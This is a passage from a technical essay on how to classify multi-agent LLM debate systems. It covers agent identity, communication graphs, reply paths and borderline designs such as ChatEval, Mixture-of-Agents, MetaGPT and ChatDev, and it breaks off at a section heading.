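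CSIRO's *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, from Australia's national science agency, does separate debate from its neighbors. It offers software developers 18 reusable designs for agent systems, which Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) also describe in a paper of the same name. Four of the designs are relevant here:

- In CSIRO's *Debate-based Cooperation*, agents receive the same question, answer it separately, send their answers to one another and adjust them. They stop at a consensus or after a fixed number of rounds.
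- In CSIRO's *Cross-Reflection*, one agent asks another to review its plan and suggest improvements.
- In CSIRO's *Voting-based Cooperation*, one agent drafts a response and holds a vote among others on how to improve it.
- In CSIRO's *Role-based Cooperation*, a planner divides up a goal and an assigner hands the parts to workers.

The debate design closely matches the procedure of Du and colleagues. Cross-reflection differs from the one-way feedback that Motger and colleagues exclude, because the review can repeat until the reviewing agent accepts the plan, so the reviewer may see the revised plan and object again. CSIRO distinguishes cross-reflection from debate by the reviewer's different job, whereas Motger and colleagues look for a discussion. A writer and a critic who argue through several drafts could therefore count as debating under the 2026 criteria but as cross-reflecting under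 CSIRO's.

The two also label some of the same systems differently. Motger and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' ChatEval as their worked example of a debate, while CSIRO gives it as an example of voting. The catalogue lists Mixture-of-Agents, in which layers of agents combine the responses of earlier layers, under role-based cooperation, but the 2026 review includes a sparse version of it as a debate. These labels don't strictly contradict each other, since developers can combine the designs, according to the catalogue, and ChatEval does end with a vote. But the catalogue is a guide for builders, whereas someone screening papers has to decide whether each system counts as a debate.

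The catalogue's categories are also not always clearly separated. CSIRO's *Self-reflection* gives self-consistency as an example of an agent reviewing its own work, although self-consistency is a form of independent voting. The voting page lists a system that does much the same thing as self-consistency.

### Testing the wording

The condition that agents "can put forward opposing arguments" may mean that the design permits opposition, or that opposition has to occur. On the second reading, three agents that all answered 15 would not be debating, but the same program would become a debate on the next question if one of them answered 12. A reviewer would then need the transcripts to classify a paper, and most papers print only a few.

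The review's choices fit the first reading. It includes the work of Du and colleagues, whose prompts never ask for opposition, and it describes an assigned stance as an optional feature that may create conflict where a task doesn't call for it. Permission is also the more practical test, because a reader can usually check it in the method description. Its weakness is that a system still qualifies if its agents always agree.

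Under the review's criteria, agents should discuss their shared task "collaboratively", which taken literally would exclude opponents who each want to win. But the review includes a system in which a prosecution and a defense argue over whether a news story is fake, so the word must mean only that the agents address the same question. The review also includes work from the oversight tradition, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, on weak models judging debates between strong ones. Its 141 studies therefore mix debates meant to improve answers with debates meant for oversight, and a reader who wants to compare results has to separate the two.

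The criteria are less clear about how different the agents' jobs may be. The exclusion covers agents that do distinct subtasks without discussion, but the table doesn't mention agents that do distinct subtasks and discuss them. The review includes PhishDebate, where separate agents inspect a website's code, address, content and branding for signs of fraud. They look at different evidence but are all judging whether the site is fraudulent, so it seems reasonable to treat this as a shared task. ChatDev, a simulated software company, is harder to place. Tillmann describes its work as a series of phases that each end when two agents agree, so it is a pipeline, but each phase may contain a discussion.

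The "multiple rounds" criterion depends on whether the initial answers count as a round. A default run of the method in Du and colleagues' paper has two rounds if they do and only one if they don't. The review treats that paper as one of the founding works on debate, so the initial answers have to count.

The review sometimes applied its criteria more loosely than its table states them. The communication structures it reports include chains, in which each agent passes its text only to the next, and these are hard to tell apart from simple information passing. It also includes a system in which a single model plays several personas, which comes close to self-reflection. The review acknowledges that the boundary with neighboring methods is "inherently fuzzy", that borderline cases required judgment calls, and that having two reviewers only partly solved the problem.

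### The criteria as questions

The criteria still classify most systems clearly. They are easier to apply as a series of questions about one configuration at a time, where the first "no" means that the configuration does not count as multi-agent debate.

1. **Are there two or more agents?** If there is only one, it can at most reflect on its own work.
2. **Do messages go both ways?** The answer is no if the agents never read each other's messages, as in independent voting, or if one agent comments on another's work and never receives a reply.
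3. **Are the agents discussing the same task?** The answer is no if each does its own part and hands over the result. Different roles or evidence are acceptable if the agents are trying to settle the same question.
4. **Can the agents argue against each other over at least two rounds, counting the initial answers?** The answer is yes if the design leaves them free to do so, even if they happen to agree.

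## First test: is there more than one agent?

Most systems that researchers call debates run on copies of a single model. Whether such a system has one agent or several depends on what makes two agents distinct. The criterion could be different models, different instructions, separate conversation records, or labels that present some of the text as another agent's.

### Four possible rules

Requiring debaters to be different models would exclude most of the 151 approaches that Motger and colleagues reviewed. They found that 81.5% run debates among copies of one model and 27.8% mix models, with some studies trying both, so at most 42 approaches would qualify. The rule would also divide single papers. In the work of Du and colleagues, it would count ChatGPT and Bard as debating but exclude three copies of ChatGPT following the same procedure. Models with different training are less likely to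 share a mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between copies, but mixing models also makes a gain harder to explain, since it may come from the stronger model and not from the exchange.

Different instructions can lead copies of one model to approach a question differently, as the referees in ChatEval were meant to do. In the review, 53.6% of approaches give agents different personas, meaning descriptions of a background, a personality or a position to defend. Another 44.4% use a single persona. Motger and colleagues place the method of Du and colleagues in this group, so a rule requiring different personas would exclude it as well. One team in the review found that personas alone might not be enough to make agents reason differently, and also gave its agents different problem-solving strategies. Bertalanič and Fortuna deliberately leave personas out, because with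 them an improvement could come from the wording of the prompts and not from communication.

Agents have separate records when the program assembles a text for each agent and can include something in one text while leaving it out of another. In the example of 6 + 18 ÷ 2, A answers 12 and C answers 15 without reading each other's answers, although the same model writes both. In a debate with turns, the second agent may read the first agent's answer before writing, but it still has its own instructions and history. The agents' instructions may be identical, as long as each agent has its own text.

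Separate records do not guarantee different answers. If the program removes all randomness and gives two copies of a model identical text, they should write the same thing. Bertalanič and Fortuna avoid this by setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0.4. Separate records also do not keep agents independent once they read each other's messages. Batra and colleagues estimate that after twelve rounds, three copies were worth little more than one independent voter for correcting errors.

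The remaining possible test is how the prompt labels each message. A typical debate prompt puts peer messages under "One of the agents' response" and the agent's own earlier answer under "This was your most recent opinion". These labels are often the only direct indication in the text of who wrote what, but a designer can attach them to any text, including text that no other agent wrote.

Separate records are the most useful of the four features for deciding whether there is more than one agent. A reader can check for them in a system's description, and requiring them includes the early debates among copies of a model without including every text that contains two points of view. The other features still affect how well a debate works, and the best-known argument for debate over self-reflection depends on several of them.

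### Can a copy correct what self-reflection misses?

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues argue that self-reflection suffers from "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer can no longer produce new ideas by reflecting, even if the answer is wrong. They suggest that this comes from biases learned in training, resistance to changing an answer, and a lack of outside feedback. In a debate, they argue, other agents can correct the bias, make up for the resistance and supply the feedback.

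One of their examples asks how many times circle A revolves when it rolls once around the outside of circle B, which has three times its radius. The intuitive answer is 3, because B's circumference is three times A's. The model answered 3, reviewed its work, concluded that it had understood the problem and used the right formula, and answered 3 again. In the debate, the negative side objected that the trip around B adds one more revolution. After a further exchange, the judge ruled for the negative side and gave its answer, 4, which is correct.

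Liang and colleagues ran debates and self-reflection for five rounds and marked by hand whether each step disagreed with the one before. Self-reflection produced little disagreement. On the translation task, they also calculated a diversity score, which is 100 minus a measure of the overlap in wording between a first answer and a later one. The score was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate. Ambiguity errors appeared in 29.0% of translations from self-reflection and 24.8% of those from debate.

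These comparisons cannot show what a second agent contributes, because the negative side was also instructed to disagree. In self-reflection, the diversity score compares an answer with the same model's revision of it, while in the debate it compares the affirmative side's answer with a reply from an agent prompted to object. One would expect a higher score in the debate even if the separate record made no difference. The experiments also ran at temperature 0, so differences between copies came from the text they received, not from random sampling. A fairer comparison would test a single model told to disagree with its own previous answer against a second copy given the same instruction.

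The three suggested causes also have different remedies. A second copy of the model has the same training, so it may well have the same biases, and only a different model offers much protection against them. An instruction to object might reduce resistance to change, whichever agent receives it. A copy with its own record can supply feedback from outside the first agent's record, but that feedback still comes from the same model.

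The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this argument as an advantage of debate over self-reflection, though it attributes the two-sided design with a judge to Du and colleagues. Later experiments in *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) partly support the argument. They compared the two-sided design with a single agent's step-by-step answer on six sets of questions. Depending on the set, debate corrected a wrong answer on 4.9% to 19.1% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3.4% to 14.0%. Corrections outnumbered new errors in every set. But the single agent answered only once, so the comparison does not show how many of the wrong answers self-reflection would also have corrected.

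Bertalanič and Fortuna tested copies more directly. They ran teams of ten copies without roles or instructions to disagree, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate was no more accurate than self-correction in any configuration, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 85.5% of the time. Seeing other copies' answers made agents willing to change their own, but the changes were not reliably better. These results may not apply to larger models or to debates with assigned sides, but they show that adding copies is not always enough to prevent degeneration of thought.

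### The same text under a different label

If copies share one model, the label on a message might matter more than which copy wrote it. Batra and colleagues tested this by swapping two responses in a debate prompt without changing their wording. When an agent disagreed with a peer after the initial answers, they put the peer's response under the label for the agent's own most recent opinion, and the agent's response under the peer's label. In the running example, A would see C's argument for 15 presented as its own earlier opinion, and its own argument for 12 presented as a peer's.

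Because a label always has a position in the prompt, the researchers also placed the section labelled as the agent's own either before or after the peer messages. They averaged the label's effect over both orders, and measured the effect of position separately by moving the section while keeping its label.

The results are in logits. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the agent previously answered X and its peer answered Y, the margin is

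m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

A margin of 0 means the model is equally likely to give either answer, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of Y by about 2.7.

| Model | Shift from the "own" label | Effect on the odds | Shift from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.749 logits | × 2.1 | −0.019 logits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.086 logits | × 3.0 | +0.024 logits |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.302 logits | × 3.7 | −0.032 logits |

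Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the answers 12 and 15. Presenting the argument for 15 as the model's own would raise the probability of 15, relative to 12, from 50% to about 68% for Qwen and 79% for Gemma. Moving the argument elsewhere in the prompt would change that probability by less than one percentage point.

The experiment shows that labelling text as "self" or "peer" in a prompt affects a model's answer even when the weights and the wording are the same. The models favoured text labelled as their own, although a different copy had written it. The result does not show that a label creates a second agent, because the same test would work with a peer response typed in advance and no other agent running. The experiment also covered only three fairly small models and one debate procedure.

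Labels are not necessary for a debate either. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed them from debates in which each of five copies read one peer. They looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed, and compared two rates. Conformity is how often the agent's next answer matches the peer's previous one, and obstinacy is how often it matches the agent's own. Their model of debate splits the difference into two parts:

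conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / S

Here b_peer and b_self are the strengths of the agent's prior belief in its peer's answer and in its own, w_peer and w_self are the weights it gives to the two labels, and S is the total belief after the update. Between copies of one model, b_peer − b_self should average zero, because either copy could have produced either answer. Without labels, w_peer and w_self should also be equal, so the formula predicts that an agent will follow its peer's answer as often as its own.

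The results came close to this prediction. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between conformity and obstinacy for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters fell from 0.608 with labels to 0.024 without them. Without labels, the agents still wrote their answers in separate calls and read each other's work. If the definition of debate required labels, deleting a few words from the prompts would stop this exchange among five agents from counting as one.

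The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Choi and colleagues usually found that agents gave too much weight to peers, while Batra and colleagues found that text had more influence on an agent when it was labeled as the agent's own. The studies used different sets of models, and one compared agents' successive answers while the other read probabilities from the model. Neither difference has been shown to contribute to the disagreement. A designer can therefore expect labels to matter, but these studies don't settle whether they make an agent stubborn or compliant.

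### Borderline cases

The four rules lead to different answers on whether systems that simulate several participants with one model have more than one agent. The table includes an ordinary debate among copies of a model for comparison.

| Case | Different models | Different instructions | Separate records | Labelled as another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies that revise their answers, as in Du and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
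| Several personas in one prompt | No | Only within one shared prompt | No | Yes |
| One response that argues against itself | No | No | No | No |
| Training on simulated debates | No | No | Only for the first two solutions | Yes |
| Reasoning that reads like a conversation | No | No | No | No |

#### Several personas in one prompt

A designer can ask a model to invent a mathematician, a teacher and a skeptic and write out their discussion. If one call produces the whole discussion, the skeptic's first words come after the mathematician's and the teacher's in the same text, so the program cannot keep the mathematician's answer from the skeptic. It also cannot give one character a private instruction, because all the descriptions are in a single prompt.

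Under the rule of separate records, this is one agent writing dialogue. It would count as several agents only if names in the text were enough. Motger and colleagues nevertheless include a system in which one model plays several personas, and a "town hall" method that generates personas to suit the task. If the program gives each of the three descriptions to a separate call with its own record, the system has three agents, even if the personas were generated automatically. Reviewers who find the word "persona" in a paper therefore need to check how many texts the program assembles.

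#### A model told to argue against itself

Fan and colleagues use a prompt that asks one agent for an answer with reasons, then an argument for a plausible alternative, and finally a choice and a confidence score for each side. They call this a "mini-debate", but it fails all four rules. Everything appears in one response, with no second record or even a label attributing the counterargument to someone else.

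The researchers also treat an agent's argument with itself as the work of a single agent. They use it to help decide whether a real debate is worth running. A small classifier takes 41 features of the response, such as hedging words and readability, together with the confidence score, and estimates whether debate is likely to correct a mistake. If so, the program starts a debate between separate agents. This used up to 92% fewer tokens than other methods and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%. The token savings come from skipping debates, so they are not evidence that arguing with oneself is as good as debating.

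#### Training on simulated debates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train one model to take part in debates, without running a full debate during training. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, works as follows:

1. The model writes eight separate solutions to a mathematics problem. The program keeps problems that produced both right and wrong answers.
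2. The program picks two solutions, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. It presents one solution as the model's own previous answer. The other follows as the work of "another agent", with instructions to find the points of conflict and either defend the previous answer or switch.
4. The model writes several new responses. Training rewards correct final answers, both among these responses and among the original solutions.

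The label "another agent" is inaccurate in one sense, since the same model wrote both solutions. But it wrote them in separate calls, so neither solution influenced the other, and they resemble the initial answers of two copies. Only one side continues after that, because the program never gives the new response to an agent that wrote the opposing solution for a reply. The training exercise should therefore not count as a debate, even if a reader accepts the two initial calls as two agents.

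The test after training, by contrast, used five separate copies of the model. Each copy answered a problem, read the others' solutions and revised its own once. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the majority vote before and after this exchange, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. After ordinary training, their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 54.2% before the exchange and 53.6% after it, a loss of 0.6 points. After training on simulated debates that paired the two most common answers, it scored 56.7% before and 61.6% after, a gain of 4.9 points.

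A model can therefore learn to use a peer's solution without practicing against a live opponent. The result also complicates any claim about what copies of one model can do, because the copies gained almost nothing from the exchange after one kind of training and several points after another. For classification, the relevant difference is that the training uses a simulated peer, while the five-copy test has separate agents.

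#### Reasoning that reads like a conversation

Some newer models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and this passage can contain questions, objections and changes of mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "society of thought", meaning text that simulates an exchange between several perspectives and arises without separate models being prompted to interact.

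They collected the reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems and had another language model look for features of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to include a question and an answer to it than that of DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to include a shift in perspective. One task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judging model identified seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including one that proposed creative wordings and another that objected when a wording added a new idea. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's.

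Kim and colleagues tested whether the judging model could tell speakers apart by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the real numbers, where 1 is a perfect match in rank. It attributed 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the model can separate people who took part in a conversation. But every transcript had at least two real speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the model can tell a conversation from one writer who raises and answers objections.

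The conversational style may still help the model reason. Kim and colleagues found an internal feature that is active in expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on an arithmetic game rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also checked its work and abandoned failed approaches more often. Part of the benefit may come from these habits rather than from the simulated exchange.

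None of this makes the reasoning a multi-agent debate, because one model with one set of instructions writes it as one continuous text, and the judging model divides it into voices afterwards. A program that runs three copies of DeepSeek-R1 and lets them read one another's answers has three agents, even if the judging model would find seven perspectives in each copy's reasoning.

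## Second test: do messages go both ways, on the same task?

Agents with separate records can still work without having a discussion. They may answer in isolation, or each may pass its text to the next agent and stop. Whether they have a discussion depends on who reads whom and when, and Motger and colleagues offer a notation for describing both.

### Links, timing and altered messages

The notation represents a system as a directed graph, written G = (V, E). V contains the agents, and E contains the permitted links between them. The link (u, v) means that agent u can send text to agent v. If E also contains (v, u), text can travel both ways. Tillmann uses graphs in the same sense, with a link meaning that one agent's output is visible to another.

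In the example of 6 + 18 ÷ 2, V = {A, B, C}. If all three agents can read one another, E has six links, because each agent sends to two others. In independent voting, E is empty. In one-way feedback, where A writes and C criticizes, E contains (A, C) and (C, A). A debate between A and C has the same two links, so we can't tell the two apart from the links alone.

The difference is in the timing, which the notation represents with E(t), the set of links active at step t. In one-way feedback, the link from A to C is active at the first step and the link from C to A at the second. In a debate, A would send its revised answer to C at a third step, and C could write again.

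The third part of the notation covers changes to a message on its way. If u sends m, then v receives f(m). In 86.1% of the 151 approaches in the review, the message arrives unchanged. In 10.6%, f shortens it.

### ChatEval with six links and with nine

Motger and colleagues apply the notation to ChatEval, the system in which several referees compare two answers. Chan and colleagues gave it three communication strategies:

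- In one-by-one, the referees take turns, and each reads what the others have already said.
- In simultaneous-talk, all the referees write at once, and the program then adds their messages to everyone's history.
- In simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer, an extra model condenses each round's messages, and the program adds the summary to everyone's history.

With three debaters, the first two strategies have the same six links and differ only in E(t), the links active at each step. The review describes one-by-one as having a single active link per step. Taken literally, that is too few, because Alice's message goes to both Bob and Carol. It would be more accurate to say that one debater speaks per step.

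For the third strategy, the review adds the summarizer to V and a link to it from each debater, for a total of nine links. This count omits the links from the summarizer back to the debaters. In Chan and colleagues' pseudocode, the program adds only the summary to the debaters' histories. Counting actual deliveries would therefore give three links to the summarizer, three from it and none directly between debaters. Bob learns of Carol's objection only if the summary mentions it. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey that sorts multi-agent systems by the same three strategies, warns that a summarizer may misrepresent what agents wrote.

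Pseudocode can also be misleading. ChatEval's pseudocode for the one-by-one strategy adds each message only to the histories of agents later in the order, so Alice, who speaks first, would never receive a message, and the system would have three links instead of six. But in the transcript that Chan and colleagues print, Alice thanks "both of you" and responds to the others' points, so she must have received their messages. When a description and a transcript conflict, the transcript is better evidence of what the agents read.

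Timing may affect the results. With three ChatGPT referees and two turns, the one-by-one strategy matched the human verdict on 60% of the 80 questions, and each simultaneous strategy matched it on 55%. The gap is only four questions, so it is weak evidence that taking turns is better. Designers can choose timing and links separately. For example, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) borrows all three ChatEval strategies and treats full or sparse connection as another setting.

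### Can an agent reply to a response?

The review excludes one-directional feedback but gives no procedure for detecting it. The notation suggests one, though the test below is an inference from it and not something that Motger and colleagues propose. An agent u has a return path through another agent v if three things happen in order:

1. v reads a message from u.
2. v writes a response, and u reads it.
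3. u writes again.

A system passes the test if at least two agents each read the other's response to their own messages. One-way feedback fails because the writer reads the critic's comment on its draft, but the critic never reads what the writer did with that comment.

#### Counting the exchanges

When agents write simultaneously, a return path takes longer than one might expect. The table follows A and C, starting from their initial answers.

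| Stage | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | Writes 12 | Writes 15 and argues that division comes first |
| First exchange | Reads C's argument and responds to it | Reads A's working and responds to it |
| Second exchange | Reads C's response and can reply | Reads A's response and can reply |
| Third exchange | Reads C's reply | Reads A's reply |

Suppose in the first exchange A objects that the expression has no brackets, so it should be worked from left to right. C could answer that the order of operations applies precisely when there are no brackets. But if the run ends after this exchange, C never sees the objection. The agents have read each other's arguments but no responses to their own.

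A rebuttal and an answer to it therefore need two exchanges after the initial answers. A writes the rebuttal in the first, and C answers it in the second. A reads C's answer only if there is a third exchange. More generally, a simultaneous run with k exchanges allows a chain of at most k responses, each to the one before.

Two agents who take turns need four messages for each to reply to a response. If A speaks first, A can reply to C's response in the third message, and C can reply to A's in the fourth. Two agents who write simultaneously need six messages, because each writes an initial answer and then one message in each of two exchanges. *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025) uses six-message debates, in which two agents answer independently in the first round and then go through two more.

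#### The case of a single exchange

According to their code, Du and colleagues' default run has only one exchange, so it fails the return-path test. But the review counts it as a debate, and a definition that excluded it would differ greatly from how researchers use the term.

A weaker condition is a better minimum for screening papers. At least two agents must each write, read the other's message and write again. Three agents that revise once after reading one another meet this condition. One-way feedback fails because the critic writes only once. The return-path test then identifies the debates in which an agent can defend its argument against an objection. A paper whose agents had a single exchange should not describe them as rebutting and defending, and a reviewer who compares results should record the number of exchanges.

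#### When a return path closes early

An agent may not get to reply even when a run has enough rounds. Tillmann describes a rule by Yin and colleagues under which an agent that gives the same answer twice stops sending and receiving messages. If C answers 15 initially and again after the first exchange, it leaves before it can read A's objection. The rule saves computation, but it removes agents that keep their answers, and those may be the agents with answers worth defending.

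How much of the earlier discussion agents can see also matters. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates on legal questions, three agents with different expert personas see only the two most recent turns of their peers' messages. If nobody takes up an agent's objection in that time, its peers can no longer see it, even though every agent can still message the others.

#### A chance to reply is not a reply

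Agents that can reply to one another may never do so. Chun and Ahmed measured how often agents mention one another in *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026). They ran several systems, each with three agents and three rounds, on mathematics, general questions and code. A language model marked every response that referred directly to another agent's answer or reasoning.

They use "debate" only when a proposer and a critic take opposing stances in front of a judge. They call the procedure of Du and colleagues "collective refinement", though Du and colleagues call it debate. Depending on the task and the model, agents referred to one another in 21% to 50% of responses in the debates and in 0.1% to 30% in collective refinement. On general questions, the figure for collective refinement was about 1% or less.

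Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a third of the responses in collective refinement are initial answers, which agents write before reading their peers. An agent may also adopt a peer's answer without mentioning it, so the low figures don't rule out peer influence. Still, they show that a design can deliver every message to every agent and produce almost no text that a reader would recognize as a discussion. A paper that reports "discussion" based on how its agents are connected should therefore include transcripts.

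### Structures that need a closer look

Most published designs are easy to place. The review gives these shares of its 151 approaches:

| Feature | Design | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Fully connected | 72.2% |
| | Structured network, such as a chain, ring or star | 23.2% |
| | Separate groups | 3.3% |
| Timing | Simultaneous | 47.0% |
| | Sequential | 42.4% |
| | A mixture of both | 8.0% |

The fully connected group includes every two-agent system. When all agents can read one another, a reviewer mainly has to count the exchanges. Structured networks take more work, partly because their names aren't standardized. Tillmann reports one scheme that lists bus, star, ring and tree, and another that lists centralized, decentralized, layered and shared message pool. The review uses M-MAD, a system for evaluating translations, as an example of both a star and a bipartite network (one with two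 sets of agents that mostly address each other). Its example of a tree has subtopics at the nodes instead of agents, so it shows how the arguments branch, not who reads whom. Drawing the links between agents is therefore safer than relying on a network's name.

#### A critic and a writer

A writer and a critic fail both tests if the critic comments only once. But if the critic reads the writer's revised solution and comments again, the critic has received a response and replied to it, so both agents have return paths. CSIRO's cross-reflection design passes for this reason.

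However, we need to check whether the program gives C its earlier comment along with the new draft. Without that comment, C is reviewing a fresh text and can't tell whether A accepted the criticism, ignored it or had a good reason to reject it.

#### Chains

Suppose each agent in a chain answers the whole question, with A sending its answer to B and B sending its answer to C. B may reject A's answer of 12, so this is more than a pipeline, but no message goes back to A. Each agent writes only once, and the chain fails even the weaker condition.

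This shows a tension in the review, which excludes one-way feedback but lists chains among the structures of debates. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) separates debate from chains more clearly. It places debate under mesh structures, in which interaction is decentralized, and contrasts these with chains, which it associates with efficiency.

The best defense of the review is that "chain" may describe a single pass through the agents, and a system can make several passes. Motger and colleagues say that sequential debates go through the set of agents repeatedly, for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree. In the sequential systems of Chun and Ahmed, for example, each agent reads all earlier responses, and with three rounds, A speaks again after B and C. This defense works for such systems, but if the last agent's text reaches the first, the structure is no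 longer a chain by the review's own definition. A chain that runs only once should not count as a debate. The review also mentions chains that served as baselines for other networks, so a paper's inclusion in the review doesn't imply that its chain was a debate.

#### Rings

The review defines a ring as a chain with a link added from the last agent to the first. In a one-way ring of three agents, A sends text to B, B to C, and C to A. A never receives text directly from B, so B's response to A's argument reaches A only if C repeats it. When all agents write simultaneously, this takes three exchanges, or n exchanges in a ring of n agents.

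The graph contains a loop, but two agents can exchange messages only if the other agents forward them. If each agent forwards everything it has received, the ring passes the return-path test. Without forwarding, it resembles a series of revisions arranged in a circle. The review counts Relay, a ring design by Yin and colleagues, as a debate, but a reader would have to check what each model forwards to know whether it passes this test.

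In other rings, each agent reads both of its neighbors. These rings pass the test after two exchanges, just as any pair of agents that read each other would.

#### Sparse links

In a sparse debate, such as a two-way ring, agents read only some of their peers. The missing links do not disqualify it as a debate, as long as some pairs of agents can read each other's responses. Eight fully connected agents have 56 links, counting each direction separately, but only 16 if each agent reads two others. The prompt in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) includes only the visible agents' responses and gives their number.

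It is less obvious whether messages can go both ways when the links between agents change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed ring with a system that draws two new peers at random for each agent before every exchange, in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* Each debate had eight copies of one model, and the initial answers counted as round 1.

Under the random rule, whether an agent reads a direct reply depends on chance. Suppose B reads A's initial answer and responds. A reads that response only if it draws B next, a 2/7 chance. A might also read a response from another agent. It draws two agents for the second exchange, and each had a 2/7 chance of reading A's answer in the first. The probability that neither did is (5/7)², so the probability that A reads at least one direct response is 1 − (5/7)², or about 49%. In a run that stops after two exchanges, only about half the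 agents can be expected to get the chance to answer a response. In the full run of 14 rounds, nearly all of them will get that chance.

The extra opportunities did not improve the answers. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy over five sets of questions was 76.3% for the fixed ring and 76.9% for the random rule after 14 rounds. Random runs that stopped at round 3 reached 77.3% using less than a quarter of the tokens. When Wang and colleagues cut the long runs short at different points, they found no reliable difference between rounds 2 and 3. At round 2 the agents have exchanged messages only once, so none can have read a response to its own argument.

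This is a weak reason to doubt that replies make debates more accurate, because the comparison between rounds 2 and 3 used the random rule, under which many agents received no direct response. It also doesn't affect classification, because the return-path test checks whether agents could argue, and a system can pass it without being any better at arithmetic.

#### A star around a judge

In a star, one central agent receives text from all the others. If the center is a judge and the outer agents neither read one another nor hear back, each of them writes once and the system fails this test. Even if the outer agents defend opposite answers and the judge weighs their arguments carefully, only the judge compares the arguments. The "MAD (n=0)" setting of Oriol and colleagues, described earlier, has this form.

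Adding a judge to agents that already read one another's messages doesn't change the result of this test, because the agents keep their links to one another. A central agent that writes back to the others is harder to classify. If it forwards their arguments, they can reply to one another through it, but if it sends only a verdict such as "continue", they can write again without having one another's arguments to respond to. ChatEval's summarizer falls between these cases because it passes on only what it keeps in the summary.

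#### Layers

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges agents in layers. Agents in the first layer answer independently. Each agent in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own, and this continues until a single model writes the final response. In the paper's diagram, messages only go forward and each agent writes once, so the system fails this test.

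But the default version uses the same set of models in each layer. If each model counts as one agent across layers, then each agent answers, reads the others' answers and answers again, much as in Du and colleagues' procedure. Whether this is a debate depends on whether a model in the second layer is the same agent as it was in the first.

The layered design isn't a debate by the criterion of separate records. Every model in a layer receives the same numbered list of responses "from various open-source models" to synthesize, and the prompt doesn't identify which response was the model's own. Only the weights connect a model's second text to its first. Missing labels alone don't rule out a debate. The unlabeled debates of Choi and colleagues still count, because each agent received its own selection of text, which included its previous answer. The distinction is a fine one, and a designer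 could turn the layers into a debate by giving each model back its earlier answer, identified as its own.

A model can evidently benefit from other models' answers without any discussion, so a gain is not necessarily due to discussion. In a version with two layers, a single model read the proposals and wrote the answer, and no model could reply to another. An automatic grader compared the answer with one from GPT-4. After adjusting for length, the system won 47.8% of the comparisons with one proposal, 56.7% with six proposals from a single model, and 61.3% with proposals from six different models.

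### Are the agents working on the same task?

Two-way messages are not enough if the agents never discuss a shared task. Two simulated software companies show how to apply this condition.

#### MetaGPT

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager distributes the work, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer writes tests. The agents communicate through documents and diagrams "rather than dialogue". The designers chose this to avoid idle chatter, and their example is a product manager and an architect exchanging greetings and asking about lunch.

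Over time, the active links mostly run from one role to the next. Each agent waits for the documents it depends on, does its part and publishes the result. The permitted links still make E look fully connected, because all the agents publish their documents in a shared pool and any agent can retrieve what it needs. Hong and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents need not ask one another for information and wait for a response.

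The engineer revises its code up to three times when a test fails, but the feedback comes from running the program, not from another agent. MetaGPT is a pipeline, and would still be one if all its agents used the same model and had excellent memory.

#### ChatDev

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also divides software development into design, coding and testing phases, and each phase into subtasks. But it assigns each subtask to two agents, an instructor and an assistant, which exchange messages until they agree or reach a turn limit. Each can read and reply to the other's responses, so messages go both ways on the same task.

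The program passes only the solutions from one phase to the next. A programmer can read the finished design but not the discussion that led to it, and can't send an objection back to the designers. The system therefore has two-way links within each subtask and one-way links between phases.

Whether ChatDev's conversations are debates depends on the subtask. In one mechanism that Qian and colleagues stress, the assistant can ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it responds. That is two-way communication about a shared task, but it is closer to taking instructions than to arguing. Code review is a better candidate, because the reviewer looks for faults and the programmer responds. It therefore makes more sense to classify each subtask and state which ones qualify than to classify ChatDev as a whole.

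The two teams disagree about whether conversation helps. Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT produces more coherent solutions than earlier systems based on chat. Qian and colleagues report a combined quality score of 0.40 for ChatDev and 0.15 for MetaGPT. Each team tested on tasks it had assembled itself, and the systems also differ in roles and instructions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of conversation.

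#### A pipeline with a debate inside

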